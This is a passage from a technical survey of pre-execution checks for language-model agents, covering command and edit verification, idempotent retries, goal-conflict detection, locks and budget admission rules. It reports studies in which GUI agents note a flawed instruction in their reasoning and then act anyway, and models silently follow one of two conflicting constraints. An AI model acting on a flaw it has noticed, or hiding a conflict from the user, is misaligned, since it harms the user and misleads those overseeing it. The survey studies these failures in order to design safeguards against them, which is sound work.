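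The benchmark's labels rest on the same tests as the verifier, although Althoubi describes them as independent. Both use `which` to identify missing programs and `bash -n` to identify broken syntax, so the verifier's perfect detection of these errors follows from the design. The 10.0% false-alarm rate is more informative, and false alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where four-fifths of the commands are invalid. If only one command in 50 were invalid, the verifier would catch about 19 errors in 1,000 commands and wrongly flag 98 valid ones.

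To reduce false alarms, Althoubi has the verifier ignore unknown options that have a single dash and several letters, since these may be several short options written together. False alarms fall to 7.0% and the detection rate stays at 95.8%, but the benchmark contains no invalid options of this type, so it could not have shown a drop in detection. In the recommended gate, only a syntax error or a missing program blocks the command, while a suspicious option produces a warning and the command still runs.

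### Code edits

For edits, Althoubi tested only the step where a program applies a change the model has already written. The benchmark has 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi set the correct final file first, then wrote the edit in several formats and changed the original file's indentation or shifted its lines to imitate a file that changed after the agent read it. Each trial ends in success, a clean failure that the agent learns about, or a silent failure, where the change is made in the wrong place.

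| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, with surrounding lines as context | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 still looks valid but overwrites the wrong code. A search-and-replace edit quotes the code it will replace, so the program can find that code even if it has moved. If the code has changed, the search fails and the agent can read the file again. Replacing a whole function by name is also risky. Even in unaltered files, 12.7% of these edits replaced the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

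Althoubi concludes that how an action is represented determines whether a check can catch a mistake. A line number contains nothing to compare with the file, so even a perfect checker given only the number and the file could not detect that the number was out of date. Similarly, if the airline's `book_flight` tool accepted "the second search result", a reordered list would lead to the wrong booking. If it required the flight number and the price the agent had seen, a gate could compare both with the current record. Developers can therefore make a mistake detectable by redesigning the tool, which may achieve more than adding another gate.

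Quoting the code is not enough, because the quotation may match in several places. When the program took the first match, exact search-and-replace made a wrong edit without reporting an error in 2.0% of trials. With approximate matching, the rate of these silent errors rose to 39% when one edit changed several places.

Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit whenever the target is uncertain. It rejects quotations that are too short, then looks for a single exact match, or a single match that ignores spacing. If it finds neither, the best approximate match must have a similarity score of at least 0.90 and lead the runner-up by at least 0.20, which is the same kind of rule that Babu and Indukuri's gate uses to choose between records. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but its strictness meant that it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with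 98% for approximate matching.

When unsure, the command gate lets an option through with a warning, while the edit program refuses to make the edit if its location is doubtful. This makes sense because an invalid option usually produces an error message anyway and a misplaced edit does not. Refusal is therefore most useful where an error would otherwise go unnoticed. It is unclear how often agents make such errors in real work. Althoubi checked only 42 commands and 9 edits from an actual model, and all of them were valid.

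### What a valid call leaves open

Suppose the agent sends a correct `book_flight` call, the airline issues the ticket, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the booking succeeded. If it gives up and the booking failed, the traveller has no ticket. If it tries again, the second call also fits the schema, but she may pay for two tickets.

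Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives this problem a formal definition. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, Γ what the agent can observe, and A the set of safe next actions. The agent cannot be sure of acting safely when

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

A better model may guess the right history more often, but it cannot guarantee the right action. One remedy is to provide new evidence, for instance from a tool that looks up the booking. The other is to make a single action safe in both histories. An idempotent operation is safe in both because repeating it has no further effect. The harness attaches a unique key to the booking and sends the same key with every retry, and the airline's server ignores any request whose key it has already processed.

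To measure how much such features help, Wang changed only the interface and kept the task, starting state, model and injected failure the same. Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) ran six groups of tasks, producing 2,385 results.

| Feature of the interface | Injected failure | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming the same call | brief interruption | recovery up 100 points |
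| State stored outside the process | process loses its state | recovery up 100 points |
| Idempotency and related guarantees | reply lost after the effect | duplicate effects down 56.9 points |
| Conditions on each write | outdated data or withdrawn permission | unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| Checking the result | false report of the outcome | wrong final claims down 27.8 points |

Wang also found that showing the model only relevant tools saved about 4,013 tokens on average, without making the right tool harder to find.

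The two 100-point gains largely follow from the design, because an agent can hardly resume a call when the experimenter has removed the means of resuming it. The effects on duplicates and unsafe changes are more informative, since a cautious model could have avoided some of these errors unaided. Wang repeated the tests of these errors with a persistent SQLite database, where the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes and the stronger ones produced none. Checking the result helped Qwen and DeepSeek but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported uncertain outcomes cautiously. Every scenario contained a deliberate fault, so the figures do not show how common these faults are.

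A gate can apply the same ideas before a retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper that responds to an ambiguous reply by waiting and then inspecting the current state. It reports success if the call's effect is present, resends the call if the effect is absent, and keeps waiting, up to a limit, if the evidence is inconclusive. In 300 simulated runs with one model, the wrapper reduced duplicate actions and left task success about the same.

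Their idempotency key is computed as

k = hash(agent, action type, arguments, time period)

The time period is a compromise, because a schema can't be used to determine whether the traveller wants a repeated booking. If the agent proposes the same booking again in a later period, the new call gets a new key and the server no longer detects the duplicate. Within one period, the server would discard a second identical ticket even if the traveller wanted both.

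To confirm that an agent has entered an invoice, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues check that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a partly completed write could leave a row with missing fields. They note that software cannot infer these conditions from the call alone, so a developer has to write them for each task.

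## Checking form: can the agent's goals hold together?

A gate has to compare the call with the agent's goals to stop a booking that would make the traveller lose her lounge access. It also has to compare the goals with one another, because no booking can satisfy goals that exclude each other.

### Four kinds of clash

Some goals logically contradict each other. With a single return ticket, the traveller cannot fly home on both Friday and Sunday, whatever the agent does.

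Other goals are compatible as end results, but the actions for one can undo what the other needs. If the user wants booking R7K2 cancelled and its seat choice copied to the new ticket, an agent that cancels first may destroy the record it has to copy. Goals can also require more of a resource than is available, such as a $380 ticket and a $50 bag on a $400 budget. Finally, some goals trade off against each other. "Cheap and fast" is the usual example, since faster flights tend to cost more.

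Only the first three kinds justify stopping the agent at a gate, because goals that trade off don't exclude each other. When actions undo each other, changing their order often fixes the problem (copy the seat, then cancel).

In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless file the fourth kind under "conflicting goal". They reviewed 55 studies and sorted the failures of language-model agents into 36 types, and their example of this type is the request "book a cheap and fast ticket". The label makes sense for planning, because the agent has to settle the trade-off. But if the airline sells a nine-hour flight for $290 and a five-hour flight for $380, a gate that treated "cheap" and "fast" as incompatible would reject the whole request, although either flight might suit her.

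A gate should let a trade-off through unless the user has set limits. "Under $350 and under six hours" sets two limits that the gate can check, and neither flight meets both, so this is a real conflict. A gate could also reject an option that is worse on both price and duration, such as a seven-hour flight for $400, if none of her other goals favours it. The choice between the two remaining flights depends on her preference. The agent can ask her or decide while planning. In a method that Zhou and colleagues describe, for example, the agent first drafts a rough plan, then resolves the trade-off when it generates the detailed actions.

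### Declared pairs and planning graphs

The goal check that requires the least computation is a lookup in a table of pairs declared incompatible, such as Basic fare and lounge access. The harness keeps a list of the agent's current goals, and the gate looks up the booking's expected result paired with each goal. Ten goals require ten lookups, and the rejection message can include the exact pair that conflicts.

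The table contains only what someone thought to enter, and it goes out of date. If the airline starts letting Basic passengers with a gold card into the lounge, the old row will block valid bookings, and a row that lists only an incompatible pair can't express the exception.

Developers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents faced the same problem two decades ago. These agents keep explicit records of what they believe, what they want and which plans they have committed to. In *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002) limited goals to a simple class that is easy to test for consistency, and found in experiments that the tests added no significant overhead. When goals clash, a preference ordering over sets of goals determines which set the agent keeps. The ordering could, for instance, favour existing goals over new ones.

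A program can also derive exclusive pairs from descriptions of the actions. Graphplan, a planner that Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995, does this with three rules. As in STRIPS, each action a has preconditions, pre(a), and lists of the facts it adds, add(a), and deletes, del(a). Actions a and b exclude each other in the same time step if any of these conditions holds, in either direction:

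| Rule | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent effects | del(a) and add(b) share a fact | one call removes lounge access from R7K2, the other adds it |
| Interference | del(a) and pre(b) share a fact | one call cancels R7K2, the other adds a bag to it |
| Competing needs | a fact in pre(a) excludes a fact in pre(b) | one call needs R7K2 to be active, the other needs it to be cancelled |

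Graphplan then extends the rules to facts. Two facts exclude each other at a given step if no single action produces both and every action that could produce one excludes every action that could produce the other. Leaving a fact unchanged counts as an action here. The program builds its graph forward from the current state, one step at a time. Exclusions can disappear as more steps become available, but facts that could hold together at one step can still do so later. If the graph stops changing while two of the goals exclude each other, no plan of any length achieves both.

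The rules apply only within one time step, so the agent can't cancel R7K2 and add a bag to it at the same time, but it could add the bag today and cancel tomorrow. For a language-model agent, the rules are most directly useful when one response contains several tool calls that the harness would run in parallel. A gate can test each pair of calls and hold one back if they conflict. However, the gate needs declared preconditions and effects for every tool, and an ordinary schema contains neither.

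The order in which an agent pursues its goals can matter even when the final state is possible. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, illustrated the problem with a block-stacking task, and Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inspire or Predict?*, use a similar one. Block C sits on A, and B is on the table. The goals are B on C and A on B. If the planner puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom, and the planner has to take B off again to free it.

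Yu and colleagues find such conflicts by drawing an arrow from each block to the block that rests on it, once for the goals and once for the current state. The goals give C → B → A and the current state gives A → C, so the arrows form a cycle. Their program removes the cycle by first planning for the opposite of the fact that causes it, here "C is not on A", and then continues with the original goals. The right first move therefore puts C on the table, which achieves neither goal, so a gate that required visible progress from every action would block it.

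### Goals that fit in pairs but fail together

If the traveller's agent has $100 for extras, it can buy any two of a $40 airport transfer, a $50 checked bag and $45 travel insurance, since the most expensive pair costs $95. It can't buy all three, which cost $135. A table of mutually exclusive pairs would miss this conflict. Graphplan's exclusions have the same limitation because they relate only two facts at a time.

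Checking every group of goals, rather than just every pair, quickly becomes impractical. A set of n goals has n(n − 1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Ten goals have 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, while 30 goals have 435 pairs and more than a billion groups.

A gate rarely needs to test every group of goals. To decide whether to stop, it only has to test the complete set, and for a single resource that test is one sum. The smaller groups are useful for explaining a conflict, because the message "your goals conflict" doesn't help an agent with twelve goals identify which ones conflict.

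The planning paper *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal unsolvable subset as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller set inside it. A minimal correction set is a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. Every correction set must include at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset. In the example, the only minimal unsolvable subset is {transfer, bag, insurance}, so there are three minimal correction sets, each containing one of those goals.

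A program can find one minimal conflict among n goals with at most n further tests. It removes one goal at a time. If the remaining goals still can't all be met, it leaves that goal out; otherwise it puts the goal back. If the traveller's list also includes a $5 seat reservation, the total is $140, but only $100 is left. The other three items still cost too much without the seat, so the program leaves the seat out. Removing any one of those three would bring the total within budget, so the program keeps them all. The gate can then return "transfer, bag and insurance cost $135, and $100 is left".

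The full list of conflicts can be long even when there are few goals. In an example by Fouilhé and colleagues, an afternoon of family errands with 19 goals contained 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Nineteen goals form only 171 pairs, so at least 53 of the conflicts involve three or more goals and would not appear even in a complete table of pairs.

They gave this task to 131 people and compared two ways of explaining the conflicts. In one group, 65 people chose questions from a menu and received template answers. The other 66 could type questions to a language model, which translated them for the planner. The menu group averaged 20.5 out of 27 and the language model group 20.8, which was not a significant difference, although the language model group rated the explanations as more helpful. Fixed wording may therefore be good enough for a gate's error message, but a language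 model reading it might respond differently from these human participants.

Unless simple addition can reveal the conflict, each of these tests is a planning problem, which can take a very long time to solve. Some planners can certify that no plan exists, but they need a full model of the domain.

### Summaries of what each goal will need

The sum above works only if each goal uses a fixed amount of a resource. Usually an agent can achieve a goal in several ways, and it hasn't chosen one yet. In *Avoiding Resource Conflicts in Intelligent Agents*, Thangarajah, Winikoff and colleagues (2002) dealt with this for BDI agents by keeping two figures for each goal: the amount of a resource that the agent will need whichever plan it picks, and the amount it might need. With a single resource, these are the smallest and largest amounts that any plan for the goal would use.

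The bus to the airport costs $15 and a taxi $40. Basic insurance costs $20 and full insurance $45. The bag costs $50. Meeting all three goals therefore costs between $85 (15 + 50 + 20) and $135 (40 + 50 + 45). If the agent has $80, the goals are certain to conflict and it should drop one. If it has $135, they can't conflict. If it has $100, whether they conflict depends on which options it chooses.

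The two figures help a gate in this middle case. The taxi would leave $60, but the bag and the cheapest insurance need $70. The gate can therefore reject the taxi even though it is well within the $100, and the agent can take the bus and still meet all three goals. A gate that compared only the taxi's price with the money left would approve it, and the conflict would not show up until the agent tried to buy insurance.

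Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, applied the same idea to conditions. For each goal, their agent records which effects are certain and which depend on the plan. It also records conditions that must stay true until a later step that relies on them. If pursuing one goal would destroy a condition that another still needs, the agent postpones the first goal. In the seat example, "R7K2 is active" must stay true until the agent has copied the seat, so the agent delays the cancellation.

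In the worst case, the size of the summaries grows exponentially with the number of goals and plans. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) describes an alternative that avoids summaries by converting the goals and plans into a Petri net, a formal model of how steps enable and block one another. Agent platforms also seem to have been slow to adopt checks for conflicting goals. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls the platforms "surprisingly naive" about interactions between goals.

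Goals are much easier to check in a BDI agent than in a language-model agent, because the BDI agent's developer has written all its plans in advance and a program can use them to work out what each goal will need. A language model makes up its plan as it goes along. A harness can still estimate the minimum cost of a goal when the prices are known, as with the bag and the bus, but it can't do this for "fix the bug" because there is no list of possible plans to compare.

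### Goals arrive as prose

All these mechanisms require goals in a form that a program can compare. The traveller wrote a sentence, so "keep the lounge access" has to be translated into a symbol, normally by a language model, and any error in that translation makes the check less reliable.

Suppose the translator writes `fare_includes_lounge = true`, and the airline also sells a lounge pass for $45. The Basic fare plus the pass costs $335, which is $45 less than Flex, and would give her everything she asked for. The gate rejects it because the fare doesn't include the lounge. If the translator had written `has_lounge_access = true`, the gate could have allowed it. The mistake is in the translation, since the gate's comparison is exact in both cases.

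Fouilhé and colleagues designed a translator for this step. It would turn "never bring kids shopping" into a formula meaning that the children are never in the shop. But they switched it off during their study so that all participants had the same task, and did not evaluate it. They tested the language model on an easier task, recognising a question's type and which known goals it concerns. The model got both right in 91 of 100 sampled questions.

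In *GIST-CMTF*, Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026) tested translating whole requests into goals. Each tool in their system has declared preconditions and effects, and a goal is a set of facts in the same vocabulary. For example, "Take care of this email" could mean `email_summarized`, `draft_created`, `email_sent` or `email_archived`. The system scores the candidates by confidence and asks the user if the best score is too low or too close to the second, the same rule that Babu and Indukuri's gate applies to records. Otherwise, it works out which tool must come next to reach the goal and shows the agent only that tool.

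The test had 120 tasks: 40 with a clear goal, 40 with an ambiguous one, 30 with missing information and 10 in which asking was the right next action. Seven models attempted each task with six methods, which makes 5,040 runs. Five of the methods are the most informative:

| Method | Success | Pursued the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees all 32 tools, no goal inferred | 53.5% | 0% |
| System commits to its most confident guess | 80.1% | 19.4% |
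| System commits to the goal most similar to the request | 82.9% | 16.7% |
| GIST-CMTF, which may ask first | 97.0% | 2.5% |
| Experimenters supply the correct goal | 99.5% | 0% |

As the right-hand column shows, agents that saw every tool often failed but never completed a wrong goal. Agents did that only after a program had chosen a symbol for them. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the test, did worse with the most confident guess (88.3%) than with all the tools and no guess (97.5%). GIST-CMTF brought it to 100%, three more tasks than with all the tools. Most of the average improvement came from weaker models such as Nova 2 Lite, which rose from 25.8% to 89.2%.

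Asking questions also had a downside. When the goal was clear, GIST-CMTF succeeded in 94.6% of runs, against 98.9% for the method that picked the most similar goal, and it asked an unnecessary question in 16.8%. The tasks were also easier than real ones, since the tools were simulated and the intended goal was always among the candidates. The test covers unclear goals, not conflicting ones, so it supports asking before translating a vague request but doesn't show how well a system would translate two clear goals that exclude each other.

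### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Perhaps the model can detect a conflict in the prose itself, which might make the translation unnecessary. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with writing instructions in *ConInstruct*. They wrote 100 instructions, had GPT-4o add constraints of six types to each, and then appended constraints that contradicted earlier ones. Human annotators checked the results. One email, for instance, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

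Good models did well when He and colleagues asked them directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. On instructions with a single conflict, DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Conflicts between constraints of different types were mostly harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both constraints were of one type, such as two limits on length, and 74.6% when they were of different types. The traveller's conflict between a fare and a lounge seems closer to the second kind.

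The models behaved differently when they simply received the instruction as a task. When it contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six models in this part, told the user about them in 45%. In the types of conflict that He and colleagues examined more closely, the models were more likely to follow the later constraint. An agent may drop the price cap just because the traveller mentioned it before the lounge.

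Once a prompt told the models to look for conflicts and ask about them, they usually did. GPT-4o asked in 96% of the instructions with one conflict, but also in 40% of those with none. If one request in 20 contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask 48 justified questions and 380 needless ones over 1,000 requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more balanced, asking in 84% and 22% of cases respectively. He and colleagues ran this part on models from 2024, and newer ones may well distinguish the two cases better.

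*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate Android apps from screenshots. Models wrote flawed versions of ordinary instructions from existing datasets, and people checked the results. Of the flawed instructions in the test, 822 defeat their own purpose, such as pressing the delete button to save a file, and 874 don't match the screen, such as pressing the red button when every button is blue. The test also contained 1,800 feasible instructions. The only correct response to a flawed instruction was to stop and report failure.

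Ten models succeeded on more than 70% of the feasible instructions on average, but on fewer than 10% of the flawed ones. Two remedies helped. One prompts the model to check whether the instruction is feasible before acting. The other, ConflictGuard, adds a step that compares the model's internal activations with a pattern typical of flawed instructions and, if the similarity exceeds a threshold, shifts the activations in a direction that makes stopping more likely.

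| Model | Stopped correctly: no help | With prompt | With ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 49.5% | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.5% | 50.3% | not applicable |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.4% | 41.8% | 77.8% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 1.4% | 3.1% | 55.4% |

These figures average the two types of flaw. ConflictGuard needs access to the model's internals, so Huang and colleagues could apply it only to open-weight models. Across five such models, success on feasible instructions fell slightly, from 75.8% to 73.2%. When they dropped the threshold and shifted the activations on every instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's success on feasible ones fell much further, from 70.8% to 46.2%.

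Some of the failures are less alarming than they seem from the numbers. An agent that ignored the slip and pressed "save" to save the file would count as wrong, although most users would be pleased. The missing red button is a broken reference rather than a conflict of goals, and a lookup could catch it if the app lists its buttons. Huang and colleagues also saw a more troubling pattern in the outputs, where the agent mentioned the problem in its reasoning and then clicked anyway. A gate outside the model has a clear advantage in such cases because it can refuse the call when a conflict is detected.

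Conflicts that emerge during a run are even harder. A small test used 50 such tasks. In one, for example, the agent found out only after several screens that the requested item didn't exist. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of the tasks. The prompt raised this to 12% and ConflictGuard to 36%. A harness that checks goals only at the start also misses conflicts that emerge later. The traveller's goals are compatible while Flex costs $380 but conflict if the price rises to $430, so the check has to run again whenever a relevant fact changes.

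If the airline's goal conflicts with the traveller's, the airline's normally takes precedence, so the agent doesn't need to ask the user. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 9,544 examples in which the developer and the user requested different tasks. Performance with a conflict, as a share of performance without one, rose by 34.3 points for one model and 19.4 for the other. A gate can get a similar effect without training if the harness records where each goal came from. But if both goals come from the same traveller, they have equal rank, and only she can choose between them.

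### Several agents and one resource

Goals can also clash between agents. Two customers' agents may both find the last Flex seat at $380 and propose to book it. Each agent's goals are consistent, and each call passes every check made for that agent alone.

The simplest protection is a lock, a record that one agent has exclusive use of something. Before `book_flight` runs, the gate tries to take the lock on the seat. If another agent holds it, the gate rejects the call or makes it wait. The database must check and take the lock in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two gates may find the same seat free at the same instant and both allow the booking. For a resource with several identical units, such as five remaining seats, a counter replaces the lock.

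An agent may crash or spend ten minutes on a detour while it holds a lock, so the lock should expire. But a slow agent may then resume and write to the record after someone else has taken the lock. The usual solution is to number locks in the order they are granted and have the database reject any write with a lower number than the highest it has received.

Locks can also cause deadlock. Suppose agent A holds seat 12A and waits for 12B, while agent B holds 12B and waits for 12A. Neither can continue. Requiring every agent to take locks in the same order, such as by seat number, prevents this. That rule is awkward for a language model that chooses each step only after finishing the previous one, so the harness may have to request all the locks at the start or cancel one agent's claim when it detects a deadlock.

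When agents rarely clash, it may be better to use version numbers instead of locks. Each record has a version number, and a write succeeds only if that number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. This is one form of the conditional write that reduced unsafe changes in Wang's experiments. If another agent has written first, the second agent gets an error and has to read the record again, which takes a few extra steps, but no agent has to wait for a lock.

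A lock controls which agent may act at a given moment, but it doesn't check whether the agents' goals conflict. If one agent aims to keep a fare below the competitor's and another aims to keep it above cost, they can change the price back and forth indefinitely, even though each uses the lock correctly. To catch this, the harness has to put both agents' goals on one list and check them as it would a single agent's.

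## Checking form: does the step fit the remaining budget?

A step can name real records, match its tool's schema and serve compatible goals, yet still exceed the run's remaining budget. Checking this takes one calculation, but the harness has to estimate how much of the budget the step will use before running it, and several agents may be drawing on the same budget.

### What a budget limits

| Limit | Invented setting for the airline's agent | What it prevents |
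|---|---|---|
| Steps | 25 turns | a loop that never ends |
| Tokens | 40,000 | a conversation that keeps growing |
| Money | $0.50 in model and tool fees | a runaway bill |
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | a long wait for a tool that has stopped responding |
| Calls per tool | 2 calls to `book_flight` | repeated purchases |

The traveller's $400 for the ticket is a separate budget, since it is her money and not the airline's.

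A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost of a task with T model calls and K tool calls as

cost = Σᵢ (p_in · n_in,ᵢ + p_out · n_out,ᵢ) + Σⱼ cⱼ

where the p's are prices per token, the n's are the input and output tokens of call i, and cⱼ is the fee for tool call j. The input grows with every turn because the harness normally sends the whole conversation again. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 20 turns send 210,000 tokens in total and 40 turns send 820,000, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the input. The airline's limit of 40,000 counts each token only once, when it enters the conversation, so it doesn't bound the bill either.

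### Runaway costs

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent repeats model calls, tool calls or handoffs because nothing effectively limits the cycle. Such a loop can run up a bill and repeat effects outside the harness, such as bookings. The paper's tool scans an agent's source code for unbounded cycles before the agent runs.

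*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) has the best record of actual losses, with 63 confirmed overruns collected from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The largest cost one user about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days. Khan searched for projects with such complaints, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a much larger figure. Two of a research system's four agents ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The story is second-hand, taken from an article on the site Tech Startups.

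Attackers can also cause overruns on purpose. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from a list of risks by the software-security organisation OWASP, covers applications that let users run a model without control, which can lead to denial of service, economic losses and theft of the model. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit cloud billing. A budget for each run limits the damage from one request, but an attacker can start thousands of runs, so the operator also needs limits per user and for the whole service.

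### The admission rule

Let B be the budget, S the amount spent so far, P the amount reserved by steps in progress, u an upper bound on the cost of the proposed step, and F a reserve for finishing cleanly. The gate allows the step only if

S + P + u + F ≤ B

At the start, S and P are zero and F is smaller than B. The rule allows a step, which adds u to P, only if S + P + F would still be at most B. When the step ends, the harness subtracts u from P and adds the actual cost c to S. As long as c ≤ u, this can't increase the sum, so S + P + F never exceeds B however many steps run. Khan proves a version of this bound without F. It depends on the estimates being high enough, the vendor reporting usage correctly and prices staying the same during the run.

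Suppose the traveller's agent has used 32,000 of its 40,000 tokens and proposes a search that returns 6,000. The booking and the final message will need another 3,000. Without a reserve, the total is 38,000, so the gate allows the search, and the 2,000 tokens left are too few to finish. With a reserve of F = 3,000, the total is 41,000, so the gate rejects the search and the agent can still book the Flex fare it has already found.

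For a model call, the harness can calculate u. It already has the input, and vendors let the caller cap the output. With n input tokens and an output cap of m,

u = p_in · n + p_out · m

At hypothetical prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 8,000 input tokens and a cap of 1,000 output tokens costs at most $0.039. Lowering the cap reduces this maximum but may cut the model off in the middle of a tool call.

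The harness still has to count the input tokens. Khan's default method estimates them from text length and adds a safety margin, so it reserves about 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Asking the vendor for an exact count brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

High estimates cause false blocks. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05. The gate let 22 tasks run and refused 18, although the run had spent only $0.0404. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

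The output cap may also not be an upper bound on billed tokens. Khan warns that vendors can bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap does not cover. Developers who use reasoning models should check what their vendor's cap includes and, if necessary, set a separate limit on reasoning.

### Checking after the call

Many systems check the budget only after each call. *BAMAS* (2025), a method for building teams of agents on a budget, ends a run once its total cost exceeds the limit. Ye and Tan's monitor also works between calls, and they acknowledge that a single call can exceed the budget before the monitor reacts.

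Khan compared the approaches on a task that makes an agent keep retrying, with a cap of $0.02. Three agent frameworks with step limits overspent in all 30 runs, as did two tools that track spending but check it only after each call. Khan's own program, which checks before each call, never overspent. The runs within each group were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one observation per system, though the mechanism is clear enough. In another test, with a cap of about half a cent, the systems with step limits spent up to 1,395% of the cap. That is only pennies, but overspending by the same percentage could be expensive with a larger budget.

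Checking the budget after each call is often good enough. If a run has a $5 budget and no call costs more than $0.04, an agent that makes one call at a time overshoots by at most $0.04. Checking before each call is more useful when one call can use a large share of the budget or when many calls run at once.

### When the tool's cost is unknown

The harness can't calculate u for a search that may return ten flights or a thousand. The simplest solution is to limit the tool's output. If `search_flights` returns at most 20 results of up to 100 tokens each, the results use at most 2,000 tokens. A timeout similarly limits elapsed time.

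Cutting off results can cause a silent failure, for instance if the tool returns only twenty flights and the cheapest was the twenty-first. Khan quotes a maintainer of the smolagents framework who decided against truncating steps because it "would introduce silent errors". The tool should therefore report that more results exist, so the agent can narrow the search or ask for the next page.

If the tool offers no such limit, the harness can reserve a generous maximum and correct it afterwards. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that does this. It records the maximum before the call and replaces it with the measured use when the call ends. If the runtime can establish that the call never started, it releases the reservation. If the call may have run and no better measurement exists, it counts the full maximum as used. For the booking whose reply got lost, this would sometimes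 count work that never happened, but it wouldn't let an uncertain call make the remaining budget look larger than it is.

A developer could instead set u from past calls, for example at the amount that 95% of them stayed under. That wastes less of the budget, but roughly one call in 20 will exceed its reservation, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

### Two agents, one budget

Suppose 60,000 tokens remain and two sub-agents each need 40,000. With a plain check, they can overspend as follows:

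| Moment | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 60,000 remaining, passes | |
| 2 | | reads 60,000 remaining, passes |
| 3 | spends 40,000 | spends 40,000 |

Together the two steps spend 80,000 tokens, 20,000 more than the remaining budget. Each check was correct when it ran, but neither marked its step's tokens as reserved.

An atomic reservation prevents this by checking and recording in one indivisible operation, just as the seat lock does for bookings:

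```text
atomically:
    if S + P + u + F > B: reject
    P = P + u
run the step
atomically:
    P = P - u
    S = S + actual cost
```

Sub-agent A now reserves 40,000. When B asks for 40,000, only 20,000 are available (leaving F aside), so the gate rejects the request or makes B wait. If A finishes after using 18,000, the harness releases the other 22,000. That makes 42,000 available, so B can start.

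Khan ran this race with live model calls. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units (one unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each call cost 23 units, and the estimate was 31 units.

| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Atomic reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split beforehand | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
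| Equal split beforehand | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The safe methods also wasted budget. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units in the budget, but reserving units for both required 62. Splitting the budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call, so none could start.

Khan implemented the split in the programming language Rust so that the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it. An ordinary lock kept spending within the cap just as well, but a developer can forget to add a lock, which isn't possible with the compiler's check. Code with a missing lock looks correct and works until two calls overlap.

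Capping the number of simultaneous requests does not solve the problem. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of agents, makes a request wait when too many others are active, but if the cap is two, both sub-agents could still start. HiveMind therefore also has a component that enforces token budgets.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* puts budgets into a wider formal agreement between an agent and whoever delegates work to it. A contract has seven parts:

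C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

| Part | Meaning | For the traveller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | input | her request and the code R7K2 |
| O | output and its minimum quality | a booking number and a short summary |
| S | skills the agent may use | the four airline tools |
| R | resource limits | 40,000 tokens |
| T | start time and duration | 10 minutes from the request |
| Φ | success criteria, each with a weight | new ticket with lounge access under $400; R7K2 cancelled |
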